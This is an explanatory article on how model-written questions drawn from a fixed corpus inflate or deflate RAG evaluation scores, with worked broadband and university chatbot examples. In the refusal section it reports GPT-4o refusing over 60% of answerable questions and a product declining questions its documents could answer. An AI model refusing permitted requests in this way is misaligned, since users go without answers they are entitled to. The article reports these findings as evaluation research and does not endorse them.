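# How Model-Written Questions from a Fixed Corpus Inflate or Deflate Evaluation Scores

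## How a test is generated from documents, and what it means for its score to be biased

A generated test is a set of questions, usually with answers, that a language model has written from a fixed collection of documents. Developers use these tests to measure AI systems that answer questions about the same documents, such as a chatbot for a company's help pages or an assistant for a physics experiment's internal notes. The result is a score like "82% correct". Users will ask other questions, often shorter and vaguer, and sometimes about things the documents don't cover. The system may do better or worse on those questions than the score suggests, and the size and direction of the gap depend on how the developers made the test.

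A question-writing model produces the test, and a second model, the system under test, answers it. Unlike a generated question, a real question comes from someone who wanted the answer and had not just read the passage that contains it.

### From a help page to a score

Suppose a broadband company publishes a help page about moving house, with this (invented) passage:

> You can take your contract with you if our network reaches the new address. Tell us at least 14 days before you move. Reconnection costs £25, and we waive the fee if you renew for 12 months.

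The company has built a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds relevant passages in a document collection, and a language model uses them to write a response (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, *ARES*, 2023). Long pages go into the search index in pieces, called chunks. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx used chunks of 1,000 words that overlapped by 200. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment at CERN. It has chunks of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and splits each into four for searching. The broadband passage fits in one chunk.

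To write the test, a program picks documents, often at random, and pastes each document or chunk into a prompt. The prompt that Es, James and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT in *Ragas* is typical. The given text must fully answer the question, the question should be of moderate difficulty, and it must not contain phrases such as "provided context". For the broadband passage a model might return:

- Question: How many days before moving house must a customer notify the company in order to transfer a broadband contract?
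- Answer key: At least 14 days.

The program stores both, and records the help page as the source passage, the one place that counts as holding the answer.

The pipeline then filters the questions. The *chATLAS* pipeline automatically checks whether each question is relevant, whether the source answers it and whether the answer key is correct, and people then inspect a sample. Some pipelines also discard a question if searching for it does not return the passage it was written from, which is called round-trip filtering.

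The chatbot then receives only the question and has to find the passage itself. The simplest measure of its search is Hit@k, the share of questions whose source appears among the first k results. If the moving-house page comes third, the question is a hit at Hit@5 and a miss at Hit@1. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit the higher the source ranks. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines it as the average inverse rank of the first relevant document, so a source in third place contributes one third. Both measures give credit only for finding the recorded source. If the company's terms and conditions also mention the 14 days, and the search returns only that page, the program counts a miss even though the chatbot has the information it needs to answer.

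Marking the written answer is harder. If the answer key says "At least 14 days", exact match would mark "14 days" wrong. Word-overlap measures would give it partial credit, but most would give more to the wrong answer "At least 40 days", which shares three of the key's four words. Many developers therefore use another language model as the judge. In *chATLAS*, the judge receives the question, the answer key and the system's answer, and returns a yes or a no. The score is the share of questions that get a yes.

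By contrast, a customer might type "moving next friday can i keep my internet". This message shares almost no words with the passage. Friday is also less than 14 days away, and the page has no rule for late notice. The test contains no questions like this because the prompt allowed only questions that the passage fully answers.

### Why developers use generated tests anyway

Before a system launches, there is no log of users' questions. Microsoft's *Generate a synthetic evaluation dataset (preview)* recommends its generator for this situation, and its example is a refund policy about as long as the broadband passage. Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), who built the generator DataMorgana, say the most common approach without a query log is to write a question-answer pair from a randomly selected document.

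Human labour is the other constraint. Van Elburg and colleagues had two sets of real questions from chatbots that companies were using, with answers that experts had checked and edited, but could not get more than 100 usable question-answer pairs from either set. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source generator, produced a multiple-choice test for a school or university subject in under five minutes and for less than two dollars.

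Ready-made public tests avoid both problems, but a model may have seen their questions or source texts in training. Van Elburg and colleagues raise this concern about SQuAD and ASQA, two public question sets built on Wikipedia. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a testing programme on blind data to reduce the same risk. Generating new questions only partly solves the problem, because if they are about an old Wikipedia page, the model has probably read that page. For this reason, *YourBench* comes with a collection of 7,368 documents that all appeared after 1 March 2025.

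The practice grew out of work on training data. Chris Alberti and colleagues published a method for generating question-answer collections in 2019, and in 2022 the InPars and Promptagator projects used large language models to write queries for documents so that they could train search systems. Two 2023 papers brought generated questions into RAG evaluation, though neither used them quite as developers do now. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions from 50 Wikipedia pages to check whether automatic quality measures agreed with human judgement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used generated questions to train the judge models that did the scoring. The generator that many developers know from the Ragas software library is documented in Ragas' *Generate a Synthetic Test Set*, but it is not in the 2023 paper by Es and colleagues.

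### What "inflated" means

The bias of a generated test, for a given system, is a difference between two averages:

bias = expected score on generated questions − expected score on the real questions of interest

"Expected" means the average over all the questions the process could have produced, or the users could have asked, not just the few hundred in hand. A positive bias inflates the score and a negative one deflates it.

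The second term in the subtraction depends on who will use the chatbot, so a developer who calls a score inflated needs to name the users. The broadband company might want to know how the chatbot will do with customers in their first month, or with its own support staff, who know the official vocabulary and type full sentences. The same score of 90% on the same test could be badly inflated for the customers and about right for the staff.

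*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a study of a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty, shows how much depends on this choice. It compares 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students surveyed before launch said they had recently needed answered. The best search set-up found the right source in its top five results for 89.6% of the generated questions and 52.7% of the real ones, an inflation of 37 percentage points. But the 52.7% covers only the 165 student questions that had a source page. The other 157 needed live data or personal details, or were too ambiguous to tie to one page. Counting all of those as misses would lower the real score to 27% and raise the inflation to 63 points. That would be harsh, since a polite refusal would be the right response to many of them. No statistical method can settle whether they belong in the comparison, because that depends on what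 the faculty wants to know.

Whether a score is inflated or deflated can also depend on what it is compared with. Models scored lower on the *YourBench* questions than on the matching parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, so scores on the generated test are deflated relative to MMLU. But users don't ask MMLU questions, and the comparison doesn't show how either test relates to real use.

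Tool documentation tends to be unclear about whether a test set represents the documents or the users. Databricks' *Synthesize evaluation sets* promises a "representative evaluation set", and its generator aims for roughly the same number of questions per page. The resulting set represents the pages, but it would represent the users only if they also spread their questions roughly evenly across the pages.

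NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes a comparable distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. How far a result generalizes depends on which questions count as "similar". Careful statistics can extend a result from 500 generated questions to all the questions that the same generator might write, but extending it to the customer with the Friday move requires evidence about customers.

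### Level, order and noise

A generated test can mislead in three ways that people often confuse. It may make every system look better or worse than it will in use. It may rank the systems in the wrong order, so that a developer picks the wrong one. Or it may have too few questions, so that another sample would give a different score. Kucia and Gawlik measured enough to examine all three problems. They tested two systems that search by meaning (dense search) and one hybrid that adds keyword matching. The table gives Hit@5 in per cent.

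| Search set-up | Generated questions | Real questions | Bias (points) | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 82.0 | 52.7 | +29.3 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 84.9 | 54.5 | +30.4 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 89.6 | 52.7 | +36.9 | 2.70 |

The level error is plain, at 29 points or more in every row. By itself it would do no harm to a developer who only wanted to choose among the three, because a bias that is equal for all systems drops out of the comparison. What matters for choosing is the difference between the biases. For any two systems A and B,

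gap on generated questions = gap on real questions + (bias of A − bias of B)

The hybrid led dense search in the same database by 4.7 on the generated test but trailed it by 1.8 on students' questions, so the generated test favored the hybrid by 6.5. Kucia and Gawlik attribute this to question length, because generated questions averaged 15.7 words and gave keyword matching many words to match, while students' questions averaged 6.8.

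They also write that generated benchmarks can "invert" the choice of a system, but these figures don't support that claim. A deficit of 1.8 points on 165 questions is three questions. It is safer to conclude that the three set-ups were about equally good for students, and that a developer who trusted the generated test would have picked the slowest, with eight times the delay of the fastest, for no visible gain. Van Elburg and colleagues saw clearer changes in ranking when they compared different answering models, and fewer when they varied only the search settings.

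Unlike bias, noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 89.6%, that gives 2.4 points for 165 questions and 0.7 points for 1,851. Kucia and Gawlik checked this directly by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 165 from their generated questions and scoring the hybrid on each. The scores varied by about 2.3 points around 89.6%. The lowest was 82.4%, still some 30 points above the score on real questions, so sampling noise in the generated questions cannot explain the gap.

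Generating more questions therefore does not correct bias, although it costs almost nothing. The company could have its model write 50,000 questions about its help pages and report a score with a tiny margin of error, but the score would still be biased.

### How the steps push the score

Every step in the broadband example can move the score in either direction. Picking pages at random brings in pages that customers never ask about, which may be easier or harder for the chatbot than the popular ones. Splitting a page into passages could separate the £25 fee from the rule that waives it. A model given only the first half may then write a simple question about the price, which raises the score, but its answer key would omit the waiver and penalise any system that mentions it. Reusing the passage's wording in a question makes the search easier, but a long, over-precise question can make it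 harder. Filtering out questions whose passages the search cannot find raises the score, while filtering out those a model can answer from memory lowers it.

A comparison with real questions shows only the net bias from these effects, some of which may cancel out. In the Warsaw study, the hybrid scored lower on real questions in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared. It scored higher on real questions about class schedules, because students typed broad keywords that easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were so elaborate that the search handled them poorly. The overall gap of 37 points includes this category, which partly offset the others.

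Errors that cancel out can make a flawed test look sound. Suppose borrowed wording adds ten points to the broadband chatbot's score and faulty answer keys take ten away. The generated score then equals the real one, and the company may conclude that its test works. If someone later corrects the answer keys, the generated score will be ten points too high. The errors also may not cancel for another system, since a chatbot that relies on keyword matching would gain more from the borrowed wording and lose about as much to the faulty keys.

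## Which documents and topics receive questions

Most generators spread their questions across the whole document collection. Databricks' generator aims for the same number of questions per page and needs only a table with each document's text and address. Developers can add a description of the chatbot and guidelines for the questions, but there is no setting for how often people need each page. If the broadband company has 40 pages of terms and conditions and a one-page guide to restarting the router, the terms will get about 40 times as many questions. Other pipelines write a fixed number of questions per document, so a subject gets more questions if the company has split it across many short documents.

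Some developers filter the collection before generating questions. Chroma, the company behind the ChromaDB database, has a model discard documents that users are unlikely to ask about. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, describe a more elaborate procedure for a competition test of 895 questions about web pages. They had a language model list topics and subtopics, searched the collection for each subtopic, and dropped pages that were too short or too long, or that a model judged dull, outdated or untrustworthy. The generator then drew pages at random from the rest, so the test's mix of topics derives from the language model's list.

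Attempts to improve a test can tie it even more closely to the collection. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) groups documents by subject and flags the groups that have too few test questions, starting with the largest. In its example, a group about data privacy and consent gets priority for new questions because it makes up 12.5% of the documents. The ranking does not depend on how often users ask about data privacy.

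Real users tend to ask about a few pages. *RAGPulse* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides 7,106 requests from one week of a university question-answering service with more than 40,000 users. The search returned a small set of chunks repeatedly and most of the others rarely. These records show what the search returned, which may differ from what people needed, so part of the pattern could come from a search engine that returns certain chunks too often.

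Concentration also depends on the setting. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million searches by AI agents, the 100 most frequent queries account for 1.51% of requests. That figure groups only identical queries, though, and one page can answer many differently worded ones. A help site also covers far fewer subjects than the web.

### How topic shares change the score

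An overall score is an average over topics, weighted by how many questions each topic gets:

score = sum over topics of (share of questions × accuracy on that topic)

Suppose the broadband chatbot has these (invented) results, and does equally well on generated and real questions within each topic.

| Topic | Accuracy | Share of generated questions | Share of real questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
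| Packages and prices | 95% | 40% | 15% |
| Moving house | 85% | 40% | 25% |
| Faults and outages | 55% | 20% | 60% |

The two scores are then:

- Generated: 0.40 × 95 + 0.40 × 85 + 0.20 × 55 = 83%
- Real: 0.15 × 95 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.60 × 55 = 68.5%

The test inflates the score by 14.5 points because the company has many pages about packages, while its customers mostly write in when something breaks. Every question may still be realistic and every answer key correct.

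The same shares can also deflate a score. If the chatbot scored 55% on packages and 95% on faults, it would score 75% on the generated test and 86.5% on real customers' questions. An even spread of questions inflates the score only if the system is weaker on the topics people ask about most.

This error cannot exceed the fraction of questions that would have to change topic, multiplied by the difference between the system's best and worst topic accuracies. Here 40% of the questions would have to change topic and the accuracies span 40 points, so the error is at most 16 points. If a system has the same accuracy on every topic, an uneven mix of topics causes no error of this kind.

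### What the Warsaw students asked about

The Warsaw chatbot answers questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabi and administrative procedures. Kucia and Gawlik generated test questions with the default settings of Google's Gemini Notebook (then called NotebookLM) and got real questions from 89 students. Two people who had helped assemble the document collection matched the students' questions to source pages. They also drew up a list of topics from the students' questions and sorted both sets of questions into those topics.

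| | Generated | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the most-used page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share of the top three pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Largest topic | Syllabi and electives (19.1%) | Class schedules (27.0%) |
| No single static source page | 0% | 49% |

The page figures for students cover only the 165 questions that had a source page (the generated set also happens to draw on 165 pages). The raw page counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because 1,851 questions will cover more pages than 165 questions, whoever writes them. The share of questions that come from the top pages is a fairer comparison, and the difference is still large. A quarter of the students' questions had the academic calendar as their source page. A search engine that could never find that page would lose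 up to 25 points on the student questions, while missing any single page would lower its score on the generated test by at most 5.5 points.

The topics also differed. Class schedules made up 27.0% of student questions and 8.3% of generated ones. Internships were over-represented fourfold in the generated set, and thesis procedures fivefold. The generated set had no questions classed under the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of student questions. Generating more questions would have helped little, because a random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, and further questions mostly covered more pages.

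Concentrated demand also makes a search score harder to interpret. Kucia and Gawlik calculated that a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 at Hit@5 on the student questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. Its score on the student questions equals that of the best of the three real search set-ups. The comparison is slightly unfair to the search engines, because the program picks its five pages with knowledge of the questions it will face. Even so, a developer who saw only a score of 0.545 could not tell whether the search was working or the students kept asking for the same few pages. The generated test avoids this ambiguity because all three set-ups scored far above 0.233 on it.

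Hybrid search lost its lead on the students' questions, but it may still help with short queries. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested search methods on 1,000 real queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia, with a median length of 5.5 words. Hybrid search returned at least one document for 72.2% of them and dense search for 62.6%. This measure is looser than Hit@5 because it counts any returned document, but the result suggests that keyword matching can help when users type the name of a topic.

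In both the Danish and Warsaw studies, generated questions distorted the choice between systems. The Danish study's most expensive method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then searches for documents that resemble it. HyDE led hybrid search by 32.9 points on generated keyword queries and by 14.2 on real ones, so the generated queries inflated its lead by 18.7 points.

Hussain and Nielbo put the contrast more strongly, writing that generated queries suggest a need for a language model's help in over 90% of cases, against 27.8% for real queries. The two figures don't seem comparable. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. By that measure, the figure for generated keyword queries would be about 40%, since HyDE found documents for 93 to 95% of them and hybrid search trailed it by 32.9 points. The gap between generated and real queries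 would still be sizeable, but much smaller than the one they report.

The Warsaw results come from one faculty and one generator's default settings, and asking the generator for short questions about common student problems might have narrowed the gap. Kucia and Gawlik note that the students, who wrote their questions in a survey, may have written more tersely than they would to a chatbot. Students often contributed several questions each, so the 322 questions are not fully independent. Only one of the two annotators labelled each question, though they discussed unclear cases together. These limitations seem unlikely to explain all of a drop of 29 points or more in Hit@5, but its exact size may not hold for other chatbots.

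### When every question has an answer

Generated questions are answerable by design, but about half of the Warsaw students' questions had no single static source page. Coverage was lowest for the topics they asked about most, with source pages for only 47% of the questions about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives. Every question about the academic calendar had one.

A test made only of answerable questions gives a chatbot no credit for refusing, asking for clarification or passing the user on to a person. Suppose chatbot A answers 90% of answerable questions correctly and handles 20% of unanswerable ones properly, while chatbot B scores 80% on both. On a generated test with only answerable questions, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. If 49% of real questions have no answer in the documents, A's score on real questions is 0.51 × 90 + 0.49 × 20, or about 56%, and B's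 is still 80%.

Developers who tune a system on such a test can end up removing its refusals. *Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes a LiveRAG competition entry that the team prepared using 200 generated questions. Their hand-written prompt told the model to say when it lacked the information, and the model refused 17% of the questions. When they let a program optimize the prompt on the generated questions, the answers came closer to the answer keys (average similarity rose from 0.668 to 0.771) and refusals fell to zero. Yet their search put the source page in its top ten for fewer than half of the questions. Other pages may have held some of the answers, but a system that never refuses here is probably guessing at times. The team suspected this too, and entered the competition with the hand-written prompt.

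Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured the effect on three commercial products. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of them. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions from an existing public set. For 18 questions, the document collected turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions to test whether the products would refuse to answer.

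| Product | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered | Answered despite no support in the documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The more willing a product was to refuse, the lower its ordinary accuracy. Gemini even gained accuracy by ignoring the documents, since 33 of its 53 unsupported answers were correct, presumably from training. Training would be much less likely to supply correct answers about a company's private help pages.

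The evidence on refusals is thin because it comes from only 18 questions, each asked three times. That is enough to distinguish Gemini from the other two products, but not those two from each other. The instructions also differed, since only the OpenAI and Gemini products were told to decline when the documents lacked an answer. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of all questions when only 1.8% lacked support, so it refused some questions that the documents could answer. A test made only of unanswerable questions would not have detected these mistaken refusals, and a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on it.

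So why don't generators simply add some unanswerable questions? Filice and colleagues left them out of their experiments with DataMorgana because it is hard to guarantee that no document in a large collection contains the answer. There are at least three ways around this:

- Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, wrote questions from recent outside articles on the same topics as the collection. They then searched the collection for each question and had a model confirm that the top ten chunks did not answer it. Systems built on GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded acceptably to only 23 to 28% of the questions. But these questions combine facts from several passages, so they are much harder than "Timetable?", and the check can miss an answer that the search fails to find.
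- Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started from questions that leading models had answered correctly, and altered the question or its passage, for instance by deleting the key fact or adding a contradiction. The best model refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single passage, and the best with several documents managed 47.4%. A refusal counted only if the model also picked the right reason for it, so models declined more often than these figures suggest. GPT-4o rarely missed a needed refusal in the single-passage test, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered.
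- *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes the cheapest method, which is to give the answering model five irrelevant documents and see whether it still answers. This works with any existing question but leaves out the search component. Irrelevant documents are probably also easier to recognise than a page on the right subject that lacks one necessary fact, such as the moving-house page for a customer who gives late notice.

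A developer can use any of these methods to find out whether a chatbot is able to refuse. To turn the result into an overall score, the developer also needs to know what share of real questions call for a refusal, and the documents do not contain that figure.

### Matching the test to demand

A developer can correct for wrong topic shares by taking the accuracy for each topic from the generated test and averaging these accuracies, weighted by the topics' real shares. In the broadband example, this changes the score from 83% to 68.5%, which is correct. Each question about faults then counts three times as much as before, and each question about packages counts 0.375 times as much.

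Reweighting makes the score noisier. Only 60 of the 300 generated questions are about faults, but after reweighting they determine most of the score. The standard error roughly doubles, from 2 points to 4. Since generating questions takes little effort, the developer would do better to generate more about faults.

A developer can take the real shares of user questions from logs after launch, and from a survey, old support tickets or a related search engine before launch. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) starts from user demand. Its topics are 2,275 common Bing queries about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and its documents are pages that people clicked on after such searches.

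Reweighting also depends on two assumptions, which *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds into its method for scores weighted to match deployment. Every kind of question that users ask must occur in the test, and within each kind, the system must do as well on the test's questions as on the users'. The second assumption is easier to see if the bias is split into two parts:

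bias = sum of (generated share − real share) × accuracy on generated questions + sum of real share × (accuracy on generated questions − accuracy on real questions)

Both sums run over topics. Reweighting removes the first part, which comes from the topic shares, but doesn't change the second, which comes from differences within topics, such as the longer and more precise wording of generated questions.

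The Warsaw results violate both assumptions. Reweighting cannot make up for the missing questions about the academic calendar, because there is no accuracy on that topic to weight. The drop in Hit@5 also remained when Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic with a standard statistical test (p < 0.001). They don't report a reweighted score, so it is unclear how much of the 37-point gap for hybrid search came from topic shares. Even if reweighting had closed the gap, it would not have corrected the difference that remained after controlling for topic.

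Reweighting topics to match their shares of students' questions can mislead. Class schedules were the only large topic where the search did better on students' questions than on model-written ones, so the model-written questions underestimate accuracy there. Reweighting would more than triple this topic's weight, and any resulting improvement in the overall estimate would come partly from one error offsetting another.

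Finer topics would probably help, because two questions about exams can lead to different pages, and nearly all students may want the same one. Some of the drop within topics could therefore still come from which pages the questions covered. The developer also has to decide which questions to count. Academic calendar questions were 7.5% of everything the students asked but about 15% of the questions that had a source page, so leaving out the unanswerable questions roughly doubles their weight.

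DataMorgana, described in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), lets the developer set the mix of questions and users before generating anything. The developer lists types of questions and users, describes each type in plain language, and gives it a probability. One example has 25% factual questions and 75% requests for advice, and another has equal numbers of experts and novices. For each question, the program draws one type from every list, picks a document, and asks a model to write a question that fits. To imitate a set of questions that experts had written about coronavirus research, Filice and colleagues asked for short questions from clinical researchers. One result was "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?", while a fixed prompt tended to give long questions about details of particular outbreaks.

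These settings can change a score considerably. Fensore and colleagues used 200 practice questions from DataMorgana, split roughly equally among four styles of phrasing. The average similarity between their system's answers and the answer key was 0.739 for long natural questions and 0.567 for short search queries. If 70% of the questions had been short search queries, with the rest split equally among the other styles, the overall average would have fallen from 0.668 to about 0.606, and refusals would have risen from 17% to about 23%. Developers should also check that the generator followed their settings. Fensore and colleagues describe a mix of 80% experts and 20% novices, but they report results for 99 questions from experts and 101 from novices.

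The added variety also makes questions less answerable from their source documents. For a government chatbot that serves citizens, a model scored how well the source document could answer each question, and DataMorgana's questions averaged 0.82, compared with 0.96 for those from a fixed prompt. The questions that failed this check cannot replace proper refusal tests, because their answer keys still contain an answer, and a chatbot that correctly declined would be marked wrong.

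Setting the shares of user and question types in DataMorgana can correct some of the differences within topics that reweighting does not. It does not correct the mix of topics, because the program still samples its documents from the collection. A broadband company that asked for 60% novices and short, misspelled questions could still get 40 pages' worth of them about its terms and conditions. To avoid that, it would have to choose the documents according to demand before giving them to the generator.

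## What the question is based on and what the system may consult

Developers use the word "grounding" for two separate choices. One is what the question-writing model works from, which may be a passage, a single statement, several linked passages or just a topic description. The other is what the system under test may consult, which may be the source passage, its own search results or nothing (closed-book). This second choice can greatly change the scores on the same questions.

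In the broadband example, the question is how many days' notice a customer must give before moving house. If the developer pastes the moving-house passage into the prompt, the model only has to read it, so a wrong answer is a reading error. If the chatbot has to search, it can also fail because the search doesn't return the right page. With no documents, the model has no source for the answer unless the company's help pages were in its training data. It may still guess "14 days", since two weeks is a common notice period, and the judge will mark the guess correct.

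The table shows what a score measures for each combination.

| Question written from | Source supplied | System searches | No documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One passage | Reading a passage | Finding and reading it | Memory of the passage, or guessing |
| One statement | Picking out a fact | Finding a specific fact | Memory of that fact |
| Several linked passages | Combining facts | Finding all the passages, then combining them | Remembering and combining facts |
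| A topic description | Not possible without a recorded source | Quality of the answer only | General knowledge of the subject |

Questions of the last kind are rare in tests for search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test about a company's internal documents, has a few high-level questions with no source document on record. According to *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), which uses the same test, these make up 10 of the test's 500 questions. Another 20 ask for information the documents don't contain, which leaves 470 that a measure such as Hit@k can cover.

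### Single facts, summaries and linked passages

The material a model writes questions from affects the type of question it writes. *Know Your RAG* (Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four types according to what the source passage offers. A single-fact question has one short answer in the passage ("What supply voltage should I use?"). A summary question has an answer with several parts, so a shorter answer is incomplete but not wrong. A reasoning question requires an inference from what the passage states, and an unanswerable question has no answer in the passage.

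They then tested how well a search engine found the source passages for existing public questions of each type. The table gives the percentage of questions whose source appeared in the top five results.

| Question set | Single fact | Summary | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 54.0 | 46.5 | 37.9 |
| SQuAD2 (Wikipedia) | 89.3 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 83.5 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
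| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 98.7 | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 70.5 | 71.9 | 69.0 |

Reasoning questions did worst in every row, though sometimes by very little. The 16-point gap on NewsQA is based on only about 124 reasoning questions, but that is enough to rule out chance as the main explanation. Each figure uses the blend of keyword and meaning-based search that worked best for that question type. On NewsQA, that was keywords alone for reasoning questions and mostly meaning-based search for summary questions. A developer who tunes a search engine on single-fact questions may therefore choose the wrong blend for users who ask other types.

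Simple generators write almost only single-fact questions. When Teixeira de Lima and colleagues gave Llama-3-70b a passage and a widely used prompt, 95% of the questions it wrote were of this type, which is unsurprising because the prompt asks for a "factoid question".

To get more variety, they had the model first extract factual statements from the passage, then merge these into summaries or draw conclusions from them. The model then wrote a question that one of the resulting statements would answer. This had limited success. When they requested summary questions, a labelling model classed 14% of the results as summaries and 75% as single facts. Requests for reasoning questions produced 38% reasoning questions and 24% unanswerable ones. The labelling model tends to call a question single-fact when all parts of its answer sit together in the passage, so the true share of summaries is probably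 higher. Even so, a developer should check the types of the finished questions rather than assume they match the prompt.

Questions can be harder when they are based on linked passages. The pipeline in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* picks one document, searches for similar ones, and prompts a model for a topic that connects them. It then writes a question that should require all of them. "Which city has a larger population, London or New York?" names everything the system has to look up, but "What is the capital of the country of birth of Person A?" requires the system to find the country before it can look for the capital. A chatbot that searches only once will often fail on the second question.

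The number of facts a question combines can change the score more than the choice of search model. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) wrote questions that each combined one to four facts and measured how often the top ten results contained everything needed to answer them. On companies' annual reports, one search model's success rate fell from 90.1% with one fact to 8.5% with four. On Wikipedia, the same model's success rate with four facts was 66.4%.

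Such questions can be quite unnatural, and Cho and Lee acknowledge that those built from more facts can turn into lists. One question asks how Meta matches accounts, which phone update limited its advertising, which laws restrict its use of data and what the EU decided on 10 July 2023. Few people would ask all this at once, so a test with many such questions probably deflates the score. A question can also inflate the score if it should need several passages but needs only one. People who checked 200 of the TRIAD questions found this problem in 9% of those from one set and 15% of those from the other.

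### Questions that make no sense without their passage

A model that writes questions with the source in its prompt may produce ones that are clear only to someone who also has the source, such as "What does the report recommend?" A chatbot that has to search thousands of reports has no way to identify which one is meant, so the test will usually mark its answer wrong. If 15% of the questions are like this, even a perfect chatbot will score little more than 85%.

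If a question makes sense only with its source passage, that fault stays hidden when the developer supplies the passage. It appears only when the system has to search or answer from memory, and it then looks like a weakness of the system.

Recent measurements suggest that the fault is common in questions about specialised documents. Cho and Lee had GPT-5 write questions from single facts and used a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, to reject any that depended on a document's layout or referred to it. The smaller model rejected 29% of the questions about annual reports, 31% of those about patents and 25% of those about US federal law, but only 5% of those about Wikipedia. A typical rejected question asked which section discusses a subject.

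The true rates are probably lower, because the filter was too strict. People who reviewed a sample agreed with only 61 of the filter's 120 rejections. That review covered five kinds of fault together. If the same error rate applies to this fault, perhaps 15% of the questions about specialised documents could not be understood on their own, plus some that the filter missed.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found a higher rate in a somewhat different task, extracting unsolved research questions from biomedical papers and other sources. A model judged only 51.6% of the extracted questions to be self-contained, rising to 85.4% after another model rewrote them. In one case the extracted text was "the pathophysiology of PSVD remains unclear", and the rewritten question gave the disease's full name, portosinusoidal vascular disorder. Checking questions during generation doesn't entirely remove the problem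 either. The TRIAD pipeline revises questions until they pass a model's checks, yet people still found 8% of them ambiguous.

Developers can reduce the fault by giving the question-writing model more context. *YourBench* supplies a summary of the whole document with each chunk, which helps when the chunk is, for example, a table without a heading. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished question instead. A model playing a typical user is told that the question is meant for a search assistant that has not seen any source text. It rejects questions about "the document" or "the guidance" but accepts one that names a specific court case, because a lawyer might well ask about that case.

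Making a question more precise can also make it too easy. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, point out that some tests make questions precise by inserting the exact name or page of the source. If the broadband question began with the title of the help page, the page would be much easier to find, and the score would be inflated.

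Real users also ask vague questions, so a developer may not want to delete every vague one from the test. These questions are a problem because the answer key expects one particular answer. CoverSynth removes an identifying detail from some clear questions and changes the expected response to a request for clarification. "What does the report recommend?" would be a fair test question with that expected response.

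### Correct sources that the test does not credit

A search can find the right answer in a document that the test doesn't count as a source. This happened in the broadband example, when the search returned the terms and conditions instead of the moving-house page. Shen and colleagues trace the fault to developers choosing a page, writing a question about it, and assuming that no other page holds the answer. That assumption is usually true in a small collection, but it becomes less likely to hold as the collection grows.

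How often it fails depends on how repetitive the documents are. Cho and Lee broke four collections into single facts and checked whether each fact also appeared in another chunk. The share that did was 63.2% for annual reports, 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for federal law and 1.4% for Wikipedia.

Suppose each repeated fact in the annual reports has one other copy, and a perfect search engine is equally likely to put either copy first. Hit@1 would then be about 32 points too low. Hit@5 would fall much less, because both copies would usually be in the top five. A score based on the chatbot's answers would not change, since both copies lead to the same answer.

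Sharma and colleagues replaced the recorded source with three other passages that shared many words with it, then tested whether a model could still answer the questions. The model could answer 32% of the questions on a law firm's files and between 1% and 10% on the other four collections.

A developer can't credit every passage that contains the answer. The law firm's files, for example, hold nearly identical documents for different clients, so the matching passage may belong to the wrong client. Similarly, *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* includes questions written from pairs of documents in which the newer one corrects the older. A search that returns only the older document should fail.

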